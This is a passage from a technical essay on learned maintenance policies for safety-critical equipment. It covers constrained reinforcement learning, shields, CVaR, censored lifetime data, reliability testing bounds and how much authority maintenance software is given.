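*Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) is an early application to maintenance. It simulates a network of ten components over 50 years. The network fails when no working route remains between its two ends, as when closed bridges cut off a town. Each component passes through four damage states, from intact to severe.

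The crew can't see the damage state directly. An inspection costs 1.5% of the price of a new component. It identifies severe damage 84% of the time and reports a severely damaged component as intact 1% of the time. The policy therefore works from a *belief*, the probability of each damage state given all past inspections and repairs. Suppose a component has a 20% chance of severe damage and an 80% chance of being intact. If an inspection reports no damage, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of severe damage to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.672), or about 0.3%.

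Andriotis and Papakonstantinou treated budget limits and risk limits differently. An agency controls its own spending, so the program can track it and cancel any action that would exceed the budget. Failures depend partly on chance, so the researchers instead used a multiplier to limit the expected cost of failures.

Without any limits, the learned policy cost less than tuned versions of several conventional policies, such as replacing components at fixed ages or inspecting them at regular intervals. The best conventional policy inspected the network whenever its estimated chance of failure passed a threshold, and gave priority to the components most likely to fail. It cost 42% more than the learned policy.

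Adding a risk limit reduced the permitted risk by only about a quarter in practice. The researchers expressed the limit as a multiple of the cost of rebuilding the whole network. A limit above 2.75 had practically no effect because the unconstrained policy already met it. With a limit below 2, the policy replaced components so often that the researchers considered it unrealistic. One reason for the small reduction is that even an intact component had a 0.2% to 0.9% chance of failing each year, which maintenance could not remove.

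Tight budgets had a larger effect. The policy cut back on inspections to save money for major repairs. Lowering the five-year budget from 20% to 15% of the rebuilding cost raised risk considerably and hardly reduced long-run maintenance spending.

All these results assume the deterioration probabilities are known. If real components wear out faster than simulated ones, the multiplier can't correct for it, because it responds only to simulated failures. In the two-policy example, if real machines fail twice as often as the model predicts, the fleet's failure rate is 2%, even though the rate in training was 1%.

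#### Compressor maintenance in SafeOR-Gym

*SafeOR-Gym*, the benchmark with the compressor plant, compares eight constrained algorithms. The plant has three compressors and cannot store its product. Each day for a month, the policy sets how hard to run each compressor, whether to start maintenance and how much product to buy. A violation score adds up penalties for servicing a compressor too early or too late, interrupting a repair, running a compressor during its repair and missing demand. The limit on this score is 25 per run. A second version of the plant adds random breakdowns.

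| Algorithm | Cost | Violations | Cost with random breakdowns | Violations with random breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 1,273 | 20 | 1,217 | 21 |
| CPO | 1,284 | 30 | 1,240 | 8 |
| OnCRPO | 1,277 | 26 | 1,244 | 103 |
| P3O | 1,188 | 752 | 1,179 | 939 |
| DDPGLag | 1,701 | 11,676 | 1,701 | 11,676 |
| SACLag | 274 | 11,461 | 274 | 11,521 |

Only TRPOLag met the limit in both versions. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with a cap on how much each update can change the policy. DDPGLag and SACLag also use multipliers, but they learn from stored records of earlier behaviour and exceeded the limit by a factor of more than 400. Whether a policy meets a given constraint can evidently depend on the training algorithm.

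SACLag had by far the lowest costs because it left most of the work undone, much as DQN did with the bearings. Yet the benchmark's combined score ranks SACLag and a closely related algorithm as the best for the version without random breakdowns. The score rescales costs and violations to between 0 and 1 before weighing them against each other, and *SafeOR-Gym* acknowledges that this can hide very large violations. For a safety-critical system, it would make more sense to discard every policy that breaks the limit and then compare the costs of the rest.

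No algorithm met the limit in three of the benchmark's eight main problems, all of which involved blending or production scheduling. A conventional optimiser can solve the versions without randomness exactly and satisfy every constraint. TRPOLag's success is also weak evidence of safety in the ordinary sense, because the violation score combines late maintenance with missed deliveries. An engineer can't tell from a score of 20 how often a compressor would break down.

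### Limits on the probability of failure

The designer can limit the probability of failure itself by scoring 1 the first time a system fails in a run and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and limiting the expected total. This total equals the probability that a run contains a failure. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou give this as a special case of their risk limit.

Constrained algorithms commonly discount the safety total in the same way as the costs, which would invalidate the calculation. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the bearing experiment, a policy that let all six bearings fail would have a safety total of only about 0.006 failures and so would meet a limit of 0.01.

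Rare failures also make the multiplier erratic. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 runs and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier after every 100 runs. Even if the policy is exactly at the limit, about nine batches in ten contain no failure, so the multiplier drifts down. Then a single failure puts a batch's measured failure rate at ten times the limit, and the multiplier jumps.

If the model is small enough, engineers can calculate the probability of failure exactly instead of estimating it from runs. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, did this for a learned policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years on a shared budget. The training reward favoured keeping all the bridges standing at low cost and had no explicit failure limit. After training, the software listed all of the roughly 28,000 situations the policy could reach and computed the chance of a bridge failure from the model's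 transition probabilities. This process, called *probabilistic model checking*, took 51 seconds.

The learned policy had a failure rate of 3.55%, although a policy with no failures exists. In the model, a bridge loses at most one condition grade a year, so timely repairs can always prevent failure. The learned policy had only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever using up its budget, so lack of money did not cause the failures.

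The time limit may explain part of the problem, because training did not penalise failures after year 20 and the algorithm therefore had an incentive to neglect maintenance towards the end. Gross tested this by making the policy treat every year as one of the last four, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. Real bridges must stand after the planning period ends, so designers should penalise policies that leave them in poor condition or train on a longer period.

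Model checking lets an engineer reject a bad policy before anyone uses it, but it doesn't make the policy safer. The 3.55% figure is exact only for the model. Gross warns that the model's deterioration rates are artificial, and in the model, inspectors always know each bridge's true condition. For a problem this small, the same software could find the lowest achievable failure probability without learning. Checking a learned policy is more useful when the full problem is too large to solve but the policy leads to few enough states to check.

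### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost in the worst 1 − α of outcomes. At 95%, it is the average of the worst twenty outcomes in every 400. For a random cost C, the standard formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

The best η is the cost that separates the worst outcomes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst outcomes exceed it.

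Suppose maintenance costs s and a failure, which has probability p, adds a loss L. The expected cost is s + pL. If p is no greater than 1 − α, the formula gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = s + \frac{pL}{1-\alpha}$$

CVaR at the 95% level gives a rare loss up to twenty times the weight it has in the expected cost. If failures occur more than 5% of the time, the worst 5% of outcomes are all failures, so CVaR stays at s + L, the cost when a failure occurs, however much more common failures become.

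Minimising CVaR at 95% is thus like multiplying the failure penalty by twenty, and it does not forbid failure. In the two-policy example, a planner who minimises expected cost prefers the cheap policy as long as a failure costs less than 513. A planner who minimises CVaR switches to the strict policy once a failure costs more than about 26. If the operator prices a failure at 25, even the CVaR planner accepts a 4% chance of failure each year.

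The wearing part from earlier sections needs a much larger correction. With a failure penalty of 10, minimising CVaR at 95% would shorten the cheapest interval from 3,825 hours to roughly 1,400, if failures are rare within the period over which the operator adds up costs. The failure rate would fall about sevenfold but would still be twenty times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To reach the limit, the operator would have to raise α to about 99.94%, planning for the worst six outcomes in 10,000.

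*Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) tested when CVaR improves a maintenance schedule. Four simulated assets shared a crew over six periods, and the crew could service one, two or three assets per period. The study used exact planning, checking every feasible schedule against 300 possible futures, so poor training cannot explain the results. It then tested the chosen schedules on 2,000 new futures. One planner minimised expected cost, and the other minimised expected cost plus half the CVaR at 90%, which makes a rare failure four times as expensive relative to planned work.

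In the best case, the planner that used CVaR moved more than half of the assets to a different period, cutting the average cost of the worst tenth of futures by 13.4% while adding only 0.2 cost units to the expected cost. This was when forecasts of remaining life were fairly accurate and the crew could service at least two assets at once. When the forecasts were very uncertain, CVaR helped little because the planner couldn't tell which asset was about to fail. Its effect on the average cost of the worst tenth ranged from a 0.4% increase to a 0.5% reduction, and with three slots per period the two planners chose identical schedules.

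*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for learning policies that minimise CVaR over the long run, without discounting. In a very small test problem, the initial policy had a CVaR of 2.21, and the learned policy reached 0.73 in all 30 repetitions of a million steps each. In an equipment-replacement example, one of the method's theoretical assumptions fails for the policy of always replacing, the kind of cautious policy a safety-critical operator might consider.

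### Average-cost learning and hybrid planners

Average-cost learning also drops the discount factor. It minimises the long-run cost per step,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]$$

where c_t is the cost of step t. Failures in the distant future then count as much as failures tomorrow, but nothing limits how many there are. Under the bearing experiment's cost model, the lowest average cost comes from letting every bearing break.

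In *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network*, Tian and Shone (2026) charge for every hour a machine is worn or broken. One repairer travels between machines in different places and can change course on the way. Their method combines a simple rule, a planner and learning.

1. The simple rule scores each machine by roughly how much cost the repairer would save per hour of travel and repair, and sends the repairer to the machine with the highest score.
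2. Before operation starts, the computer simulates this rule many times and learns how costly the future is from each commonly visited state.
3. During operation, the computer simulates what would follow each possible next move if the repairer then went back to the simple rule. This is called a *rollout*.
4. The repairer departs from the simple rule only if the simulations show with enough confidence that another move is cheaper.

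The method calculates this confidence with "reliability weights", a statistical term for how much each simulated result should count, which is unrelated to the reliability of the machines.

The researchers compared the method with the best possible policy on 412 small problems, each with two to four machines. The table gives the extra cost relative to the best policy. The fixed tour visits machines in a set order and repairs each one fully before moving on.

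| Method | Mean extra cost | Median | Exceeded in one problem out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tour | 29.6% | 17.4% | 71.1% |
| Simple rule | 8.1% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| Rollout | 2.5% | 0.7% | 6.6% |

The rollout method needed only a hundredth of a second per decision, so this kind of planning is fast enough, at least for small fleets. But its safeguard covers only cost, and a move that is cheaper on average, even with high confidence, can still make a failure more likely. Tian and Shone note that as the number of machines grows, the repairer becomes more likely never to visit some of them, leaving them permanently broken. That may be sensible for vending machines, because a broken one doesn't put anyone in danger.

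A safety-critical operator could default to a maintenance schedule that engineers have already approved, and let the learned policy depart from it only if the failure probability stayed within its limit.

Alternatively, the planner could enforce the limit, and learning could supply only an estimate of costs beyond the planner's horizon. The planner of Lee and colleagues already rejects every sequence of actions that includes a failure within 20 steps. If the learned estimate were wrong, the planner might waste money, but it would still reject those sequences. Errors in a learned forecast of remaining life could still let failures through, because the planner uses that forecast to identify which sequences include a failure.

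### Rules that override unsafe actions

A *shield* is a rule for checking every action before it is carried out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the learning algorithm only safe actions to choose from. The other lets the algorithm choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both versions limit which actions are carried out, whatever objective the algorithm optimises.

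The designer builds the shield from a model of the equipment and a definition of danger. For each action in each state, a program calculates the chance of reaching danger and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Its program calculates the chance of ever touching the lava. A maintenance shield would instead need to calculate the chance of failure within a fixed period, such as the next month, because a machine that can fail at random will eventually fail whatever the crew does.

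A shield for the six bearings would have to cover the whole fleet. One crew can service one bearing per step, so the shield must ensure that no more than one bearing is within one step of failure, no more than two are within two steps, and so on. The shield blocks any action that would break these limits. Unlike the mask that Lee and colleagues tested, this rule would prevent the crew from servicing a healthy bearing while a worn one failed.

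Small risks add up when a shield allows them repeatedly. If it permits a 0.1% chance of failure each day, the chance over a year can reach 31%. Keeping the yearly chance below 1% would require a daily threshold of about one in 36,000.

The shield must also stay on after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which calculates risks a short time ahead while the system runs, concludes that a policy trained behind a shield has no safety guarantee once the shield is removed. When every action is unsafe, the system needs a default policy, which *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) provides. Stopping the machine can be the default for a factory conveyor, but not for an aircraft's engines in flight.

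#### Errors in the condition estimate

A shield can act only on estimates of the equipment's condition. Suppose a rule takes a machine out of service when its estimated remaining life falls below 200 hours, but each machine's estimates are off by a constant amount. If these errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 100 hours, about 2.3% of machines have estimates more than 200 hours too high. Those machines fail before the rule applies, even if it is always enforced.

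With a larger margin of 520 hours, only one machine in ten million would fail before the rule applied, if the errors still follow a bell curve that far from the mean. But the larger margin also takes 320 more hours of useful life from every machine, so a better sensor may be worth more than a better scheduling algorithm.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) handles uncertainty more cautiously by tracking every state the system could be in and avoiding danger from all of them. This works if observations can rule states out. In the ten-component network of Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, any inspection result is possible in any of the four damage states, so an inspection can make severe damage unlikely but never exclude it. A shield for this network would have to accept some probability of being wrong, and a rule that replaced only components reported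 as severely damaged would miss 16% of the severely damaged ones at each inspection.

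## Why the failures that matter most are missing from the data

Shields and limits on failure probability both depend on an estimate of how the equipment fails. Engineers normally get that estimate from records of past failures, but safety-critical equipment has very few of them. The mathematician H. L. Resnikoff explained in a 1978 report, *Mathematical Aspects of Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, that these records are scarce because a maintenance programme that works prevents the failures its designer would need to study.

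Maintenance specialist Daryl Mather restates the argument in Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)*. An operator can collect plenty of data on critical failures only by letting them happen, which defeats the purpose of maintenance. Companies also tend to redesign or replace equipment after a critical failure, so the few records that exist often describe a version no longer in service.

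The records of a well-maintained fleet include the cost of every service but not the failures it prevented, so a learning algorithm trained on them has no evidence of the benefit of maintenance. DQN had this problem with the simulated bearings because its random servicing during training prevented most of the failures it needed to learn from.

### Censored lifetimes

When a crew replaces a working part at 300 hours, the operator learns only that the part would have lasted more than 300 hours. Statisticians call such a lifetime *censored*. To fit a lifetime model to a mixture of failed and replaced parts, they choose the parameters that maximise the likelihood

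$$L = \prod_{\text{failed}} f(t_i)\;\prod_{\text{replaced}} R(T_j)$$

A part that failed at age t_i contributes f(t_i) to the likelihood, the probability density of failure at that age. A part that the crew replaced at age T_j while it still worked contributes R(T_j), its chance of lasting at least that long.

Leaving out parts that were replaced before they failed can make part life look far too short. Suppose 10 parts out of 1,000 fail at an average age of 200 hours, and the crew replaces the other 990 at 300 hours. Averaging only the failures gives a life of 200 hours, while dividing all 299,000 running hours by the 10 failures gives 29,900 hours per failure.

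Even correct fitting can't show what happens at ages no part has reached. Suppose an operator replaces parts at 300 hours, and out of 37,000 parts, one failed, at 250 hours. Two Weibull models fit this record about equally well.

| Model | Failures expected among 37,000 parts by 300 hours | Chance that a part fails by 1,000 hours | By 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 3, scale 10,000 hours | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
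| Shape 6, scale 1,732 hours | 1.0 | 3.6% | 91% |

If the operator trusts the first model and extends the interval to 1,000 hours, it expects one part in 1,000 to fail before replacement. If the second model is right, about one in 27 will. The single failure at 250 hours favours the second model by a factor of only 1.16. Favouring the true model by 20 to 1 would take 10 to 16 failures on average, which means several hundred thousand replacements at one failure per 37,000 parts. Nobody would want to collect that much data when each failure can kill someone.

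Under condition-based maintenance, crews remove parts because they look worn, but standard fitting methods assume that the decision to remove a part has nothing to do with how much life it has left. Suppose 100 parts reach 5,000 hours, ten of them are visibly worn and would fail within the next 1,000 hours, and the crew removes those ten. If the other 90 run on without trouble, the records show no failures between 5,000 and 6,000 hours. An algorithm fitted to those records could easily rate the inspection at 5,000 hours as a waste of money, even though a tenth of the parts would fail without it.

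Records may also be wrong about what the crew did. Mather describes a British utility whose system showed that crews had completed 100% of scheduled tasks, when they had completed about 25%. Crews were skipping jobs they considered useless or harmful. A policy trained on those records would attribute the equipment's reliability to work that was mostly never done.

### How much failure-free running a target needs

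An operator with no failures at all can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, a run of n hours without a failure would have less than a 5% chance. To support aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an operator therefore needs three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. Thirty years of failure-free service by the same fleet supports a bound of only 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

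Testing a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes 30 million operating hours. Ten machines running 8,000 hours a year would need 375 years to reach that total, but 1,000 machines would need less than four. Operators of very large fleets can therefore test the less extreme targets directly, provided they accept that they would discover a bad policy through an accident.

The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes during the n hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test evidence to come from the same version of the software as the reliability claim. An operator that retrains its maintenance policy every three months would have to restart the count of hours each time, or find another argument that the new version is no worse than the old.

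### Two arguments from 1993 about software

Two 1993 papers examined whether anything other than waiting could establish such low failure rates for software, and both concluded that statistical methods could not.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered three approaches. The first is to run the program and count failures. If a program has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, the average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000.

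The second approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one re-analysed experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to below 0.001 after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The third is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the failures are independent, the system fails at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But suppose two versions fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate more than 300-fold. An earlier experiment with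 27 versions of one program found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with the test results. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving a further t hours at

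$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered a case with a median life of a million hours and only 1,000 hours of testing, and found that the observer essentially had to believe in the million-hour median before the test began.

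Butler and Finelli found an exception that may cover maintenance policies. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, needs an average of only 1.3 years of testing to reach its first failure at the target rate. Maintenance policies are similarly slow. If a policy makes one decision a day, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per decision, so 125 million correct decisions would support a claim that the policy meets the limit. Testing that many decisions at a hundredth of a second each would take about two weeks of computing.

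However, judging whether each decision was correct requires knowing whether the part would have failed. Finding this out with a real part takes months, so a fast test has to use a simulator. The test can then show that the policy works in the simulation, but not how real parts fail.

### Combining tests with prior evidence

The usual reply to these papers is that engineers already know the design, have checked parts of it and have experience with similar equipment. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor use such knowledge without claiming more than it supports. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal, and the method then finds the least favourable complete belief consistent with it.

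Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let p be the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. In the worst case, the rate equals ε if the system met its goal and lies just above p if it did not. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

$$c = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

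and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Classical statistics require 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The method requires 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million given only 10% prior confidence.

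For a maintenance policy with a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and a design goal of 10⁻⁸, the formula gives the following.

| Prior confidence that the goal has been met | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% or more | none |

A fleet of 1,000 machines could run 8.3 million hours in about a year. The method's weakness, shown in the last row, is that prior belief can replace testing entirely. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, even 90% prior confidence leaves 830 million hours of testing, or nearly 280 years for the 1,000 aircraft. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the stated belief doesn't distinguish between rates below the goal.

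#### Where 90% confidence could come from

A developer's record of successful systems is hard to use as evidence that the next one will succeed. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. But a system counts as a success here only if it met its ultra-low failure rate, and the developer would have needed billions of hours to establish that for all ten.

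Engineers generally can't prove that a machine-learning system is correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system, simple enough to verify, can be a better source of prior confidence in the whole. In maintenance, this could be a shield that enforces an approved maximum interval whatever the learned policy recommends. The confidence would then come mainly from the interval and the equipment's history under it, and little from the learning.

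#### What a failure does to the argument

In conservative inference, a single failure can add thousands to the number of successes required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many times a safety program must act correctly before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 demands. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 successes without a failure. Under one conservative version of that belief, the number is 46,861. A single failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320, respectively.

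Under some weaker prior beliefs, no number of later successes can restore the claim after a single failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that it only reflects how little the assessor's evidence rules out. They also warn that most such calculations assume demands are independent, and that small departures from independence can change the answer a great deal. The departure would be large in a fleet whose bearings all came from one bad batch.

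The records must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. Some records count the monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Assessors who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious. A maintenance log has a similar gap if it contains only "bearing replaced" and not whether the old bearing was sound, worn or broken.

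### Run-to-failure tests

Engineers can get failure data safely by breaking parts on a test rig, and they usually raise the load to save time. Littlewood and Strigini accept evidence from such tests for mechanical parts, because a part that survives unusually high stress can be expected to survive normal stress. They find no comparable scale of stress for software.

Engineers still need a model to estimate life at normal load from a test at high load. A heavier test load gives quicker results but increases the error if the model is wrong. For example, the life of a ball bearing is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so a bearing tested at four times its normal load should fail 64 times as fast. If the true exponent for that bearing is 2.5, it fails only 32 times as fast, and the engineers overestimate its normal life by a factor of two.

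Overloading a part in a test can also make it fail differently from how it would in service. A bearing that breaks after two hours on a rig fails before corrosion or missed lubrication can affect it. Early in the jet age, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up because stress had concentrated at the corners of their square windows. Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that pressurisation tests had missed the problem because they did not reproduce flight conditions closely enough.

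Mather suggests getting data more cheaply by testing how much life was left in parts that crews have already replaced. This could settle the earlier question about the two Weibull models. Suppose the operator takes 100 parts that were replaced at 300 hours and runs them on a rig, at normal load, until they reach 1,000 hours. If the second model is right, there is a 98% chance that at least one will fail, compared with 9% if the first is right. The test takes 70,000 rig hours and endangers nobody. It works because the two models disagree most at ages that parts never reach in service under the maintenance schedule.

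### Remaining-life forecasts when conditions change

A forecasting algorithm needs examples of parts with a known remaining life, and only parts that have run to failure provide them. Developers therefore often train on laboratory tests, such as Lee and colleagues' bearing tests, which ran at a few fixed combinations of speed and load, although the load in service can be different every day.

How much harm a change does depends on what the forecast measures. Suppose a bearing lasts 10,000 hours at the load used in training, but higher production increases the load by 20%. Under the cube law, the bearing wears 1.73 times as fast and lasts about 5,790 hours. A forecast based on running hours would still predict 4,210 hours of remaining life when the bearing broke.

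If a forecast is based on a correct measurement of wear but the old rate of wear, its error shrinks as failure approaches. When it predicts 200 hours of remaining life, the bearing has about 116. A crew that can respond within a day has plenty of time, but one that visits every 150 hours may arrive too late. The safety margin therefore has to cover both the forecast error and the delay before anyone acts on the forecast.

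Somebody has to compare the forecast with real outcomes to find such errors. In a well-run fleet, crews replace each part before it fails, so nobody learns how much longer it would have lasted. The replacement is uneventful whether the forecast was too pessimistic or slightly too optimistic. Running a sample of removed parts to failure would reveal the difference here too.

### Simulators and digital twins

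A simulator can produce millions of failures, but only of the kinds its builders included. Before the crash, a simulator of the MD-11's engine mount based on Boeing's analysis would have treated a broken bearing race as harmless. A billion simulated flights would have produced no accidents from a broken race, so a cost-minimising policy trained on them would have learned to skip the inspection.

Running a simulator for longer cannot reveal a type of failure that the simulator leaves out. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that theirs omits a type of failure that occurs once in a million hours, that possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the aviation limit.

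A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular machine, which its operator updates with readings from that machine. These readings can correct an assumed wear rate, and would have revealed the increased load in the bearing example, but they can't correct the model of a component that has no sensor. They also come from a machine that crews maintain on the existing schedule, so the twin's predictions for a much longer maintenance interval remain extrapolations.

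Simulation is more useful for rejecting maintenance policies than for approving them. If a policy fails too often even in a simplified simulation, as Gross's bridge policy did, engineers can reject it without further testing. Butler and Finelli wrote of experiments on ultra-reliable software that "negative results are possible, but never positive results", and simulated maintenance tests have the same limitation.

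### Precursors and near misses

Accidents are rare, but the cracks, leaks and worn threads that precede them are more common. If a dangerous crack appears once in 100,000 hours and one crack in 100 leads to an accident, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a million hours, a fleet would have about ten such cracks, enough for a rough estimate of the crack rate, but it would take about 100 million hours to have ten accidents.

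The second number is much harder to estimate. Investigators identified ten failures of MD-11 bearings before the crash in Louisville, none of which had brought down an aircraft. If each had the same chance q of causing an accident, the probability of ten harmless failures would be (1 − q)¹⁰. This stays above 5% until q reaches 26%, so the ten cases were compatible with a one-in-four chance that the next broken bearing would destroy an aircraft. Most of the confidence that it would not came from Boeing's structural analysis.

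Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by examining what happened in each case. The damaged lugs found in 2002 and 2007 were much more informative than the absence of crashes, because they contradicted the assumption that a broken race would leave the lugs sound. A policy trained only on a yes-or-no accident label would have missed this evidence.

### Pooled service records

The FAA approves new airliner designs on the basis of tests and calculations, and most turn out to be as safe as predicted, which appears to contradict the argument. Downer argues that these predictions are accurate because they rest on hundreds of millions of flights in earlier airliners that were nearly the same. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, investigate every accident and near miss, and often wait to adopt a new technology until military aircraft have used it for decades.

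Concorde, whose safety target led to the 10⁻⁹ limit, lacked that history. It made roughly 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal accident, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. Downer calculates that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. It had flown for 24 years without a fatal accident before then, but even 50,000 flights without a crash would not support an upper bound below 6 crashes per 100,000 flights.

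Downer's explanation suggests introducing a learned maintenance policy by letting it depart only slightly from the existing schedule at first. With small steps, the operator doesn't need to know which failure model is right. In the example of the two Weibull models, lengthening the interval from 300 hours to 330 raises the chance that a part fails before replacement by 33% under one model and 77% under the other. Going straight to 1,000 hours raises it 37-fold or about 1,350-fold.

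Small steps can add up, however, as they did when Alaska Airlines stretched its greasing interval fivefold. For the reasons above, the lack of accidents after each step is almost no evidence that the longer interval is safe. The operator has to measure wear on the parts it removes, and stop extending the interval if they are wearing faster than expected.

Pooling also works only among machines that are alike in the ways that affect failure. If nine operators have a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and the tenth, with the same equipment but poor lubrication, has a rate of 10⁻⁵, the pooled rate is about 10⁻⁶. This overstates the risk for the first nine operators and understates it about tenfold for the tenth, who most needs a warning.

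### Learning from cheap failures

None of this is much of an obstacle when a failure costs only money. Suppose a plant has 100 conveyor bearings like those in the earlier worked example, each running 8,000 hours a year and replaced at the cheapest interval, 3,825 hours. Together they fail between 11 and 12 times a year. If a new learned policy doubled that number without changing the amount of servicing, the plant manager would probably notice within a year. The mistake would add roughly a third to the maintenance bill, and the extra failures would provide data for correcting the policy.

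The manager can even get information by deliberately running a few bearings until they break. Mather considers data collection a sound basis for maintenance decisions about such failures, though he thinks the gains are small because the failures cost little.

If the same 100 parts are safety-critical and the crew replaces them every 316 hours, one of them fails about every 12 years. Accidents would be far too rare to show that a new policy had doubled the failure rate, or to provide data for correcting it.

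## Where learned maintenance decisions are used and how they are approved

When a failure can kill people, operators have to consider in advance what happens if the software is wrong. The consequences depend mostly on how much authority they give it.

| Authority | What the software changes | If it misses a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts | It adds checks to the approved schedule | The scheduled task still takes place |
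| Planning | It chooses when and where crews do required work, within approved limits | The task still takes place by its deadline |
| Replacing or postponing tasks | It removes or delays required work | Possibly nothing else catches it |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found maintenance to be one of the four main uses of AI in around 250 case studies, according to HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (2025). In aviation, monitoring software mostly supplements the existing maintenance programme, according to the presentation *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*.

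The nuclear industry is considering all three kinds of authority. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a workshop where regulators, operators and vendors discussed software that reads many plant sensors. The proposed uses ranged from early fault detection and maintenance scheduling to justifying operation closer to the plant's limits.

### How much a tool must prove

The wearing part from earlier sections shows how the burden of proof grows. Its failure rate must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and crews replace it every 316 hours. If the operator adds an alert tool but keeps that interval, the part would still meet the limit even if the tool missed every fault. A false alarm might lead to a needless replacement costing €1,000.

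If the operator instead relies on the tool to extend the interval to 1,000 hours, the failure rate without the tool would rise to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the tool has to catch at least 90% of failures in time. If the operator drops the interval and replaces parts only after an alert, nearly every part eventually depends on the tool, which can then miss only about one failure in 1,120.

| Use of the tool | Share of failures it must catch | Catches in a row needed to show this with 95% confidence |
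|---|---|---|
| Alerts only, interval stays at 316 hours | none | none |
| Interval extended to 1,000 hours | 90% | 29 |
| No fixed interval | 99.91% | about 3,350 |

Engineers could plausibly test 29 failing parts on a rig. Testing 3,350 would take a very large programme, and a single miss would lengthen it.

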